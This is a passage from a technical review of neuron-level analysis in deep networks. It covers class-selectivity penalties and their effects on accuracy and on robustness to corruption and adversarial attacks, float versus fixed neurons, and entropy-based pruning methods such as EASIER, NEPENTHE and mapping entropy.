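S = (1/L) Σₗ (1/Uₗ) Σᵤ SIᵤ

Here SIᵤ is the class selectivity index of neuron u, Uₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, and L is the number of layers. S is the average index within each layer, averaged over the layers. Averaging within layers first keeps the deeper layers, which have more neurons, from dominating S. S excludes the output layer, because its neurons must be selective for the network to classify inputs.

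If α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity. For a network with an average selectivity index of 0.35, the added loss is 0.35 at α = −1 and 1.75 at α = −5. If α is positive, selectivity lowers the loss, so training encourages it. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training.

Each training step calculates the selectivity index in the loss from only its own batch of images. For their main network, Leavitt and Morcos used batches of 4,096 images from 200 classes, or about 20 images per class. They calculated their reported selectivity values from the whole test set. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starts.

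### Less selectivity, equal or better accuracy

The main network was ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| α | Average selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | not significantly different from α = 0 |
| 5 | not given | about 25% |

Every penalty tested from α = −0.1 to −2.5 raised accuracy, with the largest gain at −1. Ordinary training had therefore produced more selectivity than was best for this network. Some selectivity was still useful, since accuracy fell further and further once the average selectivity index dropped below about 0.10.

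The penalty did not improve accuracy in two other networks, both trained on CIFAR-10, but it could remove most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy. In ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, the average selectivity index started at 0.22. Dividing it by about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and dividing it by about 20 lowered accuracy by two percentage points. In a network modelled on VGG-16, the index started at 0.35. Dividing it by five lowered accuracy by half a point, and dividing it by ten lowered it by about one point.

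Rewarding selectivity harmed all three networks, even at the smallest positive α. Penalizing it at the same strength did far less damage or even helped, which suggests that the harm didn't come only from adding a loss term that competes with the cross-entropy. At a strength of 2, ResNet18 was six points more accurate with the penalty than with the reward.

The reward could also have lowered accuracy by making neurons useless rather than selective. In ResNet20, it increased the number of dead neurons, which would reduce the network's capacity. Leavitt and Morcos retrained the network with a "leaky" ReLU, which passes on a fraction of a negative sum instead of setting it to zero. This eliminated the dead neurons, but accuracy still collapsed.

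Neurons that get a high selectivity index by responding to almost no images don't explain the early losses either. At α = 0.7, ResNet20 had already lost five points of accuracy, although most of its neurons still responded to more than 80% of images.

The effect of penalising selectivity depended on the layer. Penalising it in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. In the last three layers, the penalty raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only when it was weak, while ResNet20 became less accurate. This fits the ablation results of Ranadive and colleagues, who found selective neurons more important than random ones only in the last block of layers.

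### Did the selectivity merely move?

The penalty applies to each neuron's own index, so a network might lower it by spreading a selective signal over several neurons. For example, with ten equally common classes, a neuron that outputs 1 for class 1 and 0 otherwise has an index of 1, as does a neuron that does the same for class 2. The network could replace these two neurons with their sum and with their difference plus 1. The sum is 1 for both classes and 0 otherwise, so its index is 0.8. The other new neuron outputs 2 for class 1, 0 for class 2 and 1 otherwise, so its index is 0.38. The average index falls to 0.59, but the next layer can still recover both original signals by adding and subtracting. Adding a positive constant to a neuron's activations is an even easier way to lower its index without losing information.

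In the first of two checks, Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how different two sets of activations are while ignoring added constants and any reversible linear mixing of neurons. If the penalty had only mixed the neurons in this way, penalised networks should have been about as close to ordinary networks as to one another. They were further from ordinary networks than from one another at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. The penalty had therefore done more than mix the neurons, but this check does not show whether the difference lay in selectivity.

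In the second check, they looked for hidden selectivity. For each layer, they searched one set of images for the mutually perpendicular combinations of neurons with the highest average index, then measured the index on another set. They subtracted each combination's minimum value before computing its index, which would also expose selectivity hidden behind a constant. The highest index they could find fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the combinations had lost selectivity too.

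In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest index hardly depended on the penalty, so these layers probably kept their selectivity in mixtures of neurons. One would expect this just before an output layer that has to separate the classes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a network can do without selective neurons than that it can do without selective combinations of them.

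It also does not show that neurons can be uninformative, because the selectivity index is low even for an informative neuron that has a different activation level for each class. Leavitt and Morcos confirmed that the penalty lowered the precision of each neuron's strongest images too, but precision would also fail to identify such a neuron as informative. The penalty may even have raised mutual information, as batch normalisation did.

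### Is selectivity needed early in training?

It is puzzling that networks learn selective neurons if they do so well without them. Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity during training to look for an explanation. In their 50-layer ImageNet network, selectivity rose sharply in every block of layers within the first few thousand batches. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle blocks but stayed high in the last one.

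To test whether this early peak mattered, they applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle blocks at α = −20. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy was much lower throughout. When it began after five epochs, the network did almost as well as an unpenalised one. Starting after one epoch was equally harmless, so only the first pass through the data seemed critical. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also reduced accuracy.

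This result is compatible with that of Leavitt and Morcos, who applied their penalty from the start and saw accuracy rise, because they saw the largest gain at a mild strength, α = −1. At that strength, Ranadive and colleagues found little difference between penalised and unpenalised networks, regardless of when the penalty began. The harm appeared at −5 and became large at −10 and −20. Leavitt and Morcos also found that strong penalties reduced accuracy, so both studies found that a network tolerates a mild penalty from the start but not a severe one. Ranadive and colleagues also found that even a severe penalty on the early and middle blocks does little harm if it starts late enough.

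The two-point gain did not reappear at α = −1 in the larger network. But these runs lasted only 20 epochs instead of the full 90, so a gain could have appeared later.

The claim that early selectivity is essential is less well supported. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the severe penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so a network that misses the early peak can still learn the task. Only the networks penalized throughout training had not recovered after 60 epochs.

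The size of the penalty may matter more than selectivity itself. At α = −20, an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. The cross-entropy of a network guessing among 1,000 classes is about 6.9, so the two terms are almost equal at the start of training. A network with no useful features yet can reduce its loss quickly by making its neurons respond alike to everything. After five epochs, it has useful features, and losing them would increase the cross-entropy. Training with an equally large penalty on some other property of the neurons would help to show whether the effect comes from the size of the penalty or from selectivity.

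The batch size raises a similar doubt. Ranadive and colleagues trained with 256 images at a time, and a random batch contains only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, most with a single image. If the penalty used a selectivity index computed on each batch, as in the original method, it would have discouraged neurons from responding more to one image than to another, whatever their classes. That would have interfered with learning much more broadly than a penalty on class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos describe scaling their method to large numbers of classes as an open problem.

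Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early peak reflects a shortcut. In the first epochs, the activations of early and late layers were unusually similar, as they would be if the network were computing something close to a linear function. Class-selective signals from early layers could then pass almost unchanged to the output and allow rough classification until the network learned better features. If so, the selective neurons in the early layers of a trained network are mostly left over from early training. The similarity between layers is consistent with this explanation, but Ranadive and colleagues did not test whether later layers used the signals in this way.

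### Robustness to corrupted images

All the accuracies so far are for clean images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same penalty and reward to study corrupted images. They used existing test sets of images with blur, noise, contrast changes and other corruptions at five levels of severity.

Lower selectivity made the networks more robust to corrupted images. ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, averaged over all corruptions and severities, rose from 13.5% with ordinary training to 17% at α = −2, with gains for all 15 types of corruption. Penalizing selectivity also helped for 14 of 15 types in a 50-layer network, and for 14 of 19 types in ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Rewarding selectivity did not affect ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images until α exceeded 1, when accuracy declined.

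Only a small part of this gain comes from the penalised networks also being better at clean images. An ordinary ResNet18 classifies 51.57% of clean images and 13.5% of corrupted ones correctly, a ratio of 0.26. At that ratio, a two-point gain on clean images would have added about half a point on corrupted ones, rather than the observed 3.5.

The results for individual types of corruption are less clear-cut after this adjustment. In an earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos divided accuracy on the most severely corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, the penalty made ResNet18 more robust to 12 of the 15 types of corruption and ResNet20 more robust to 15 of the 19.

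Leavitt and Morcos also tried the reverse experiment, using AugMix, a method that makes networks more robust by training them on random mixtures of altered images. It lowered selectivity about as much as a penalty of α = −0.1 or −0.2. They conclude that selectivity and robustness each affect the other. That conclusion is a little too strong, because AugMix could lower selectivity for reasons unrelated to robustness, but the result does show that the two tend to change together under a quite different training method.

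### Robustness to adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, in whatever way is most likely to make a particular network get it wrong. The fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value and moves every value a small distance ε in the direction that increases the loss:

attacked image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Projected gradient descent repeats this in many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within a limit.

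Against both attacks, the effect of selectivity was reversed. The higher a network's selectivity, the less accuracy it lost as the attacks grew stronger. (One sentence in the 2020 paper states the opposite, apparently by mistake, since it conflicts with the paper's conclusions.) When the attacks changed the images very little, differences in accuracy on clean images hid this effect. The ResNet20 networks with the highest selectivity also didn't follow the pattern, probably because they were already so inaccurate on clean images.

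A network can appear robust only because its gradients are too uninformative to guide an attack. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos designed attack images using ordinary networks, then tried them on the networks whose selectivity had been changed in training. The more selective networks were still more robust to strong attacks, so uninformative gradients do not fully explain their robustness.

The repeated attack was fairly mild. Its steps were only 0.0001 long, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 40 steps used in one analysis can change a value by at most 0.004. This is about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, far below the stated limit of 16. The advantage of selective networks might not survive a longer attack.

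Selectivity also made no difference to accuracy on "natural" adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs chosen because they fool networks. Leavitt and Morcos tested 2,957 of them and found similar results at every value of α. The protection is therefore specific to attacks that follow the network's gradients.

To test the reverse, they used a standard defence, training networks on images attacked by projected gradient descent. This killed some neurons and raised the average selectivity of those that remained active. Stronger attacks during training raised it more.

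### Gradients and dimensionality

The same change in training can protect a network from corruption and expose it to attack. An attack can change the output far more than random noise does, even when both move each pixel value by the same amount. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values. Suppose that an output's slope with respect to each value has the same size, g, but may be positive or negative. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the output by 12,288εg. Moving each value up or down by ε at random typically changes it by only about 111εg, because most of the effects cancel out. Steeper slopes therefore matter much more under attack than under random noise.

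Leavitt and Morcos measured the size of the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input value, and found that it grew as selectivity fell, meaning that less selective networks had steeper slopes. This explains fairly directly their vulnerability to attack, but not their resistance to corruption, since steeper slopes would, if anything, make corruption more harmful.

They then measured how strongly small changes to the input affected each hidden neuron. For each neuron, they divided the standard deviation of its gradient size across images by the mean. A neuron with gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four images scores 0, while one with gradients of 0, 0, 0 and 4 scores 1.73. Neurons in selective networks scored higher and also differed more from one another, although the difference between neurons was less consistent in the later layers of ResNet18. Leavitt and Morcos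 argue that less selective networks give an attacker more to target, because most neurons can be relied on to respond. The variation between neurons supports this argument better than the variation between images, because an attacker recalculates the gradient for each image and so gains little from a neuron that responds equally to all of them.

Their other explanation concerns dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. To estimate it, they counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance and divided by the number of neurons. Less selective networks had higher-dimensional activations in the first nine or so layers of ResNet18 and in every layer of ResNet20. They then subtracted the activations for damaged images from those for clean ones and measured the dimensionality of the difference. It was higher in less selective networks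 for both kinds of damage, and in the early layers attacks produced a much larger increase than corruptions.

Activations with more dimensions may give an attacker more useful directions to choose from, while an untargeted corruption may act mostly along directions that do not alter the answer. This would reconcile the two results, but the evidence for it is a correlation across networks that also differ in selectivity and in their slopes. Researchers could test it by changing the dimensionality of the activations while holding selectivity constant.

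### Entropy and robustness

Selectivity and activation entropy are different properties, so we cannot tell from these results whether networks with high-entropy neurons are more robust. Truong and Hasson provide some evidence on this. They arranged the 121 neurons of one layer in an 11 × 11 grid and added a penalty to make neighbouring neurons alike, as they loosely are in the brain's maps. One version of the penalty acted on differences between neighbours' incoming weights, and another on differences between their activations. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks at each of six penalty strengths and ten without the penalty.

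Networks with similar weights resisted noise best when the noise affected the weights into the output layer. On MNIST, they lost 5% to 10% of their accuracy, compared with 10% to 20% for networks with similar activations. Ordinary networks also did worse. With noisy images, the advantage over ordinary networks was less clear. Similar weights generally worked better than similar activations on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they did so only when the noise was strong. At the strongest penalty, these networks roughly matched or beat the ordinary ones.

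Similar weights also tended to raise the neurons' average entropy. On CIFAR-10, entropy was higher than in ordinary networks at every penalty strength. On MNIST, it was higher only at the two weakest penalties, whereas resistance to weight noise was greatest when the penalty was strong. Since the most robust MNIST networks did not have unusually high entropy, entropy is unlikely to explain their robustness.

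A change of scale could explain part of the resistance to weight noise. A network can shrink a layer's incoming weights and biases and enlarge its outgoing weights, which reduces the penalty without changing the network's output. If this makes the activations ten times smaller, noise of a fixed size in the outgoing weights disturbs the next layer's inputs only a tenth as much. Scaling the noise to the size of the weights would rule out this explanation. The same objection does not apply to noise in the images.

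The study also complicates the idea that lower dimensionality explains robustness. Strong penalties on weight differences lowered the dimensionality of the activations, which Truong and Hasson connect with greater resistance to noise. But in the selectivity experiments, the networks that resisted corruption had higher dimensionality. The two studies measured dimensionality differently and used different networks and kinds of damage, but dimensionality alone is evidently not enough to predict how robust a network will be.

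### Float and fixed neurons

Entropy describes how a neuron's activation varies across a set of inputs, but robustness depends on what happens when one input changes slightly. Jiang, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *On Neuron Activation Pattern and Applications*, separate these two kinds of variation by distinguishing "fixed" neurons from "float" neurons. A ReLU neuron is fixed around an input if no small change to that input can switch it on or off; otherwise, it is a float neuron.

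Four hypothetical ReLU neurons show that a neuron's entropy does not determine whether it floats. Suppose a small input change can shift each neuron's sum by up to 0.1, and entropy uses two bins split at zero.

| Sum before the ReLU | Activation entropy | Under small changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for half the inputs, −5 for the rest | 1 bit | fixed |
| 0.05 for half the inputs, −0.05 for the rest | 1 bit | floats |
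| 5 for every input | 0 | fixed |
| 0.05 for every input | 0 | floats |

Jiang and colleagues argue from theory that networks which generalise better have more varied activation patterns across inputs, and so higher entropy overall. But many float neurons around an input make its prediction easier to disturb. On this account, the ideal neuron is the first in the table, which distinguishes between inputs but has a wide margin around each. Ranking neurons by entropy would not separate it from the second neuron in the table.

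Jiang (2024), in *Interpretability of Feed Forward Neural Network from Activation Perspective*, divides a network's weaknesses in a similar way. As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network behaves like a linear function around an input, and how far its output moves depends only on that function's slopes. Jiang calls this weakness "Lipschitz vulnerability". "Float vulnerability" comes from neurons switching on or off, which changes the linear function itself. The Jacobian that Leavitt and Morcos measured can reveal only the first kind, because it describes the slopes at a single point.

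Jiang tested how common float neurons are by running 1,000 slightly noisy copies of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images through VGG-16 networks. The thesis also describes a classifier that amplifies the contribution of float neurons during training and suppresses it during prediction. This classifier was more robust than the methods Jiang compared it with, which supports the idea that the switching of float neurons causes errors.

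### Which neurons are fragile?

The selectivity and topographic experiments compare whole networks, so they don't show which neurons inside a network are fragile. Even if more selective networks are less sensitive overall, the more selective neurons within each network could be more sensitive, because Simpson's paradox can arise between networks as it does between layers. In that case, someone who relied on the comparison between networks and protected the least selective neurons would protect the wrong ones.

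In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured each neuron's sensitivity by how much its behaviour changed between clean and attacked versions of the same images. The most sensitive neurons contributed most to the network's predictions under attack. Training on attacked images made neurons less sensitive, and stabilising the sensitive ones improved robustness.

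Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, disturbed a neuron's activation directly and measured how robust the network's output was. They then designed attacks that targeted only a single sensitive neuron. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these attacks found adversarial images nearly as effectively as attacks on the full model. They also used the properties of sensitive neurons to design a training penalty that can make networks more robust to several kinds of disturbance while maintaining accuracy on ordinary images.

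The two definitions cover different halves of the same path. For a small change to the input, the part of the change in the output that passes through one neuron is roughly

change in output ≈ (change in the neuron's activation) × (slope of the output with respect to that activation)

Zhang and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can change a neuron's activation, and Suri and Evans measured how much influence the neuron has on later layers. A ranking of fragile neurons needs both factors, because a neuron is harmful only if a small change to the image can alter its activation and that alteration affects later layers.

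Neither selectivity nor entropy includes either factor, so how they relate to a neuron's fragility has to be measured. One could compute each neuron's selectivity index, entropy and sensitivity in a trained network and correlate them within each layer. Repeating this at several values of α would show whether the penalty makes every neuron easier to disturb or makes the network vulnerable through only a few neurons.

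## Choosing neurons to prune by entropy

Pruning is a practical test of the claim that low-entropy neurons matter less. If the claim is true, a network should work about as well after an engineer deletes the neurons whose activations vary least. But engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it, and retraining can repair the damage from a poor choice of neurons.

### Retraining can hide a poor choice

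He and colleagues pruned a speech recogniser with five hidden layers of 1,024 sigmoid neurons. It misidentified 20.79% of the speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. They ranked the neurons by two-bin entropy, by the average size of their incoming weights, and by the average size of their outgoing weights. Removing 1,000 neurons raised the error rate to around 40%. After retraining, networks pruned by any of the three scores did about as well as the original. Networks pruned at random generally did worse, but their error rates were still within about one percentage point of the original's. Outgoing weights gave the best results, so He and colleagues used them rather than entropy in their larger experiments.

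Luo and Wu used entropy to remove half the neurons from each of the first ten convolutional layers of VGG-16. They computed the scores on ten images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then retrained the network briefly after pruning each layer and for longer at the end. Accuracy rose from 68.36% to 69.12%, and the pruned network needed less than a third as much arithmetic. When they pruned all ten layers at once and retrained for the same number of epochs, accuracy was 58.82%. Both versions chose neurons by entropy, so the ten-point difference came from the retraining schedule.

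Luo and Wu also trained the smaller design from scratch, which gave 67.00%. Starting from the surviving neurons' trained weights therefore added about two points, though keeping randomly chosen neurons might have provided some of that gain too. Little of their best-known result, a network with 16.64 times fewer parameters, came from entropy pruning, which alone made the network only 1.05 times smaller. As *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, the result includes the reduction from replacing the fully connected layers, which held about 89% of the parameters.

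Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, tested whether the choice of neurons matters after retraining. They pruned VGG-16 and a 50-layer residual network at random and by several scores, including entropy, share of zeros, weight size and gradient size. Randomly removing 25% to 50% of the neurons gave the same performance as the best pruning methods. Random pruning also did comparable damage before retraining, and the network recovered about as quickly and with about as little data. They conclude that the network recovers because it can relearn rather than because the ranking is good.

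High accuracy after retraining shows that a smaller network can do the task, but not that the deleted neurons were the least important. Testing the ranking requires comparing it with random pruning and measuring accuracy before retraining.

### Removing a layer's ReLU

Deleting neurons often saves little time on a graphics processor, which computes many neurons in a layer at once but must work through the layers in order. Quétu and colleagues therefore use entropy to reduce the number of layers. Their method, EASIER, works as follows:

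1. Train the network and measure its accuracy on validation images.
2. Run the training images through it and compute each neuron's on/off entropy.
3. Average this entropy over the neurons in each layer.
4. In the layer with the lowest average, replace the ReLU with a function that passes every sum through unchanged.
5. Retrain the network and measure its accuracy again. Repeat from step 2 until accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

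This works because a ReLU doesn't change the value of a neuron that is always on. Suppose such a neuron computes 2x + 3y + 1 from two activations, x and y, in the previous layer, and has an outgoing weight of 0.5. It always adds x + 1.5y + 0.5 to a neuron in the next layer, which could compute that amount directly from x and y. If every neuron in a layer is always on, multiplying the layer's weights by the next layer's weights gives a single layer that can replace both. A neuron that is always off adds nothing to the next layer, so it can be deleted.

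Entropy is zero for both always-on and always-off neurons, so it does not show which remedy to use. Step 4 leaves always-on neurons unchanged, but an always-off neuron with a sum of −3 will output −3 instead of 0. The published algorithm makes the same replacement for the whole layer and relies on retraining to correct the error. A layer of rare-class detectors would also have a low average entropy, even though its ReLUs keep each detector's output at zero for the other classes.

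Quétu and colleagues compared EASIER with two other ways of removing layers. Layer Folding trains the network with adjustable activation functions and removes those that become almost linear. EGP, described below, prunes individual weights. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the number of layers removed in brackets. Swin-T is a vision transformer, and MobileNetV2 is a convolutional network designed for phones.

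| Network | Original | Layer Folding | EGP | EASIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 17 layers | 92.47% | 90.65% (1) | 92.00% (3) | 92.10% (8) |
| Swin-T, 12 layers | 91.66% | 85.73% (2) | 86.04% (6) | 91.41% (7) |
| MobileNetV2, 35 layers | 93.65% | 89.24% (9) | 92.22% (6) | 93.16% (12) |
| VGG-16, 15 layers | 93.50% | 86.46% (3) | 10.00% (1) | 93.61% (8) |

EASIER did best on most of the seven datasets tested, but removing layers sometimes lowered accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, Swin-T fell from 75.78% to 68.46% after EASIER removed three layers. Layer Folding was more accurate than EASIER on two datasets, by 1.4 and 0.78 points, when each removed the same number of layers from VGG-16.

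It is unclear how much of this success comes from choosing layers by entropy. When Quétu and colleagues removed the eight ReLUs from ResNet18 and trained it from a random start, it reached 91.56%, only about half a point less than EASIER. This network evidently needs few of its ReLUs for CIFAR-10, and removing eight others might have worked too. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen layers would show how much choosing by entropy helps.

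Removing layers does not always make a network faster. With eight layers removed, ResNet18's running time on an RTX A4500 graphics card fell from 3.32 to 1.55 milliseconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it rose from 135 to 149 milliseconds. Merging two convolutional layers that each cover 3 × 3 patches gives one that covers 5 × 5 patches, which small devices handle less efficiently.

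### How removing single weights can collapse a layer

Pruning single weights usually means removing the smallest ones, which makes the network sparser but leaves it with the same number of layers. In *Can Unstructured Pruning Reduce the Depth in Deep Neural Networks?*, Liao, Quétu and colleagues (2023) also remove small weights, but their method, EGP, takes more of them from layers with low average entropy and small average weights. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, EGP removed 98.4% of the weights and brought three layers to zero entropy, with an accuracy of 93.12%. Ordinary pruning of the same number of weights gave 92.73% accuracy and left no layer removable.

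Liao, Quétu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Collapse Can be Induced by Unstructured Pruning*, explain why weight pruning lowers entropy. As a neuron loses incoming weights, its sum depends less on the input. If it loses all of them, only the bias remains, so the neuron is always on or always off. When they pruned ResNet18 in seven rounds by the ordinary method, the average entropy of the lowest-entropy layer fell from 0.647 to 0.055 bits but never reached zero.

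The improved method, NEPENTHE, skips neurons that already have zero entropy when it chooses weights to remove. It reduced the entropy of three layers to zero and raised accuracy from 91.66% to 92.55%. The entropy of the sixth-lowest layer was 0.942 bits, compared with 0.797 in the original network, so some of the computation probably moved to other layers. These results do not show that neurons with naturally low entropy are unimportant, because the pruning itself lowered the entropy and retraining let other neurons compensate.

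EGP can also ruin a network by switching off a whole layer. In the VGG-16 experiment in the table, it reached zero entropy this way, and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Residual networks are safer because their shortcuts can carry information around the switched-off layer.

### Scoring a subset by mapping entropy

All these methods score each neuron separately, even if they then average the scores over a layer. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele and colleagues instead score a whole subset of neurons by how well it preserves the statistics of the full layer. Their score, mapping entropy, needs no labels or gradients.

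They record whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative for every input, which gives one pattern φ per input, and count how often each pattern occurs. If they keep only some of the neurons, several full patterns may look alike. They add up the probabilities of these patterns and divide the total equally among them:

p̄(φ) = P(Φ) / Ω(Φ)

Here Φ is the part of the pattern that the kept neurons show, P(Φ) is the share of inputs that produce it, and Ω(Φ) is the number of full patterns that match it. *Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features* (Aldrigo, Menichetti and Potestio, 2024) applies the method to an earlier kind of network. It specifies that only patterns observed in the data count, so the probability is not spread over patterns that could have occurred but did not.

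Mapping entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original probabilities and these averaged ones:

S = Σ p(φ) log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)]

A lower value means the subset loses less information. Suppose a layer has three neurons, U, V and W. U and V are duplicates that are positive for half the inputs. W is independent of them and positive for 80% of the inputs.

| Pattern of U, V, W | Share of inputs | Average if only U and V are kept | Average if only U and W are kept |
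|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| +, +, − | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| −, −, + | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| −, −, − | 10% | 25% | 10% |

Keeping U and V gives a mapping entropy of 0.28 bits, while keeping U and W gives zero. Ranking by activation entropy would lead to keeping U and V, the worse pair, because each has 1 bit and W has only 0.72. Scoring subsets can therefore avoid keeping two copies of the same neuron.

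If only one neuron can stay, however, mapping entropy favours W over U, the opposite of Luo and Wu's rule. Holtzman, Giulini and Potestio (2022), in *Making sense of complex systems through resolution, relevance, and mapping entropy*, derive an equation that explains why:

S = H(kept neurons) − H(all neurons) + Σ P(Φ) log Ω(Φ)

H(all neurons) is the same for every subset. Aldrigo and colleagues add that, with enough data, the last term depends only on how many neurons are kept. The method then selects the subset of a given size with the lowest joint entropy, which can be low because its neurons vary together. In one of their ten-neuron networks, with two independent blocks of five, subsets of three neurons from the same block had lower mapping entropy than mixed subsets. The method can therefore favour redundant neurons as well as avoid them.

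### What the method selected

Mele and colleagues first trained "student" networks to imitate smaller "teacher" networks. One student had ten hidden neurons and its teacher had two, so the student ended up with several near-copies of each teacher neuron. A good subset of the student's neurons should contain copies of both. When the researchers built a student from exact copies, the best pair contained one copy of each teacher neuron. With a five-neuron teacher and 25 student neurons, the best five also included one copy of each.

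The exact-copy result is less impressive than it looks. The ten neurons can produce only four patterns, each with a true probability of one quarter. Averaging equal probabilities leaves them unchanged, so with unlimited data every subset would have a mapping entropy of zero. The correct pair comes out best only because 30,000 random inputs do not divide into exact quarters.

In the trained students, the copies were slightly imperfect. The best pair now followed the same teacher neuron, and the method had to keep four of the ten neurons, or 15 of the 25 in the larger network, to represent all the teacher neurons equally. Mele and colleagues interpret the extra neurons as a measure of the remaining variation between copies. A simpler explanation for the redundant pair is that the method selects for low joint entropy. Two near-copies of one neuron have a joint entropy of little more than 1 bit,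 compared with 2 bits for copies of different neurons.

The Gaussian-process experiment used artificial patterns of 50 values. In one class, values stayed similar over longer distances than in the other. Of the network's 30 hidden neurons, 15 became "localised", with weights concentrated on a few inputs, and 15 became "oscillatory", with weights that alternated in sign. Either group alone could separate the classes.

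| Training epoch | Mapping entropy, 15 localised neurons | Mapping entropy, 15 oscillatory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| about 200 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.33 |

Early in training, the method chose almost only localised neurons. By epoch 1,000 it still did so for very small subsets, but for subsets of ten or more it chose almost only oscillatory neurons. It rarely mixed the two groups.

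The selected subsets were also usually more accurate than random subsets of the same size. The advantage was clearest with 8 or 12 neurons and was gone by 22. Before testing, Mele and colleagues readjusted the output bias of every pruned network, because otherwise accuracy would have been close to 50%. This adjustment normally requires labels, although choosing the neurons does not.

They then trained a 30-neuron network to distinguish ones from sevens in randomly shifted MNIST images. When they kept 3 to 12 neurons, the selected subset typically did much better than most random subsets and often nearly as well as the best of them. With only two neurons, every subset did poorly, and with larger subsets the choice made little difference. These results are better evidence for the ranking than accuracy after full retraining, because the surviving hidden neurons kept their original weights.

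### The cost of scoring subsets

Ranking 30 neurons by activation entropy takes 30 calculations, but finding the best 15 to keep by exhaustive search means checking 155 million subsets. Mele and colleagues checked every subset of the ten-neuron student. For larger layers, they used simulated annealing, a search that repeatedly swaps a kept neuron for a discarded one. To avoid getting stuck, it accepts some swaps that worsen the score, but fewer as it proceeds. Aldrigo and colleagues ran 48 such searches for each subset size in a network of 100 neurons. Such a search may miss the best subset, and there are more than 10¹⁵² ways to halve a layer of 512 neurons.

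Wide layers pose a more basic problem, which faster computers would not solve. Holtzman and colleagues show that mapping entropy is zero whenever all the full patterns that look alike are equally common. If a layer is so wide that every input produces its own pattern, all the patterns are equally common and every subset scores zero. Solving this would require far more data, or dividing the layer into smaller groups, which would lose some of the advantage of scoring neurons together.

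### Entropy against weights and gradients

Mele and colleagues compared their subsets only with random ones, so it is unknown whether mapping entropy beats simpler scores. Comparisons for activation entropy are mixed. Luo and Wu's pruned VGG-16 gained 0.45 points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) with a 3.24-fold reduction in arithmetic. Pruning by Taylor saliency, which uses gradients, lowered accuracy by 1.44 points at a 2.68-fold reduction and by 3.94 points at 3.86-fold. But the Taylor figures came from a different study with its own retraining method, and Luo and Wu's experiment shows how much retraining can matter.

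The NEPENTHE study makes a more controlled comparison with simple baselines that remove the layers with the smallest total weights or gradients. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, removing one layer with either baseline reduced accuracy to about 10%. But totals are a crude score, because early layers score low just for having few weights. In Swin-T, the baselines were much more competitive. The table includes the four datasets on which all three methods removed the same number of layers. PACS and VLCS are collections of images in several styles or from several sources.

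| Swin-T, layers removed | Original | Smallest weights | Smallest gradients | NEPENTHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 91.54% | 89.22% | 89.21% | 92.29% |
| PACS, 2 | 97.10% | 96.10% | 95.70% | 95.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 | 75.60% | 75.12% | 74.54% | 72.58% |
| VLCS, 1 | 86.58% | 84.62% | 84.15% | 85.27% |

Weight-based scores also differ greatly. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compares four of them in the language model Llama-3.2-1B, removing 10% of the neurons in the layers it prunes. Pruning by the range of each neuron's incoming weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, far less than pruning by the other three scores. Those three, which include the standard weight norm, raised it by two to three orders of magnitude on one test. Beating one weight-based score therefore does not show that entropy is better than we
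ights in general.

Weights and activity measure different things, so combining them may work better than using either alone. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) scores each connection by multiplying its weight by the number of pulses the sending neuron emits. With 80% of connections removed, pruning by this score gave 98.4% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for pulse counts alone. Mittal and colleagues similarly proposed multiplying a neuron's entropy by its mean activation, so that a neuron whose activations vary but are all tiny gets a low score.

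## Ranking neurons in language models

A language model predicts text instead of sorting inputs into classes, so researchers have to choose a property of the text to compare its neurons with, such as a review's sentiment or a document's language. They also have to combine a neuron's many activations on each text into one score, and search through as many as millions of neurons.

### One activation per token

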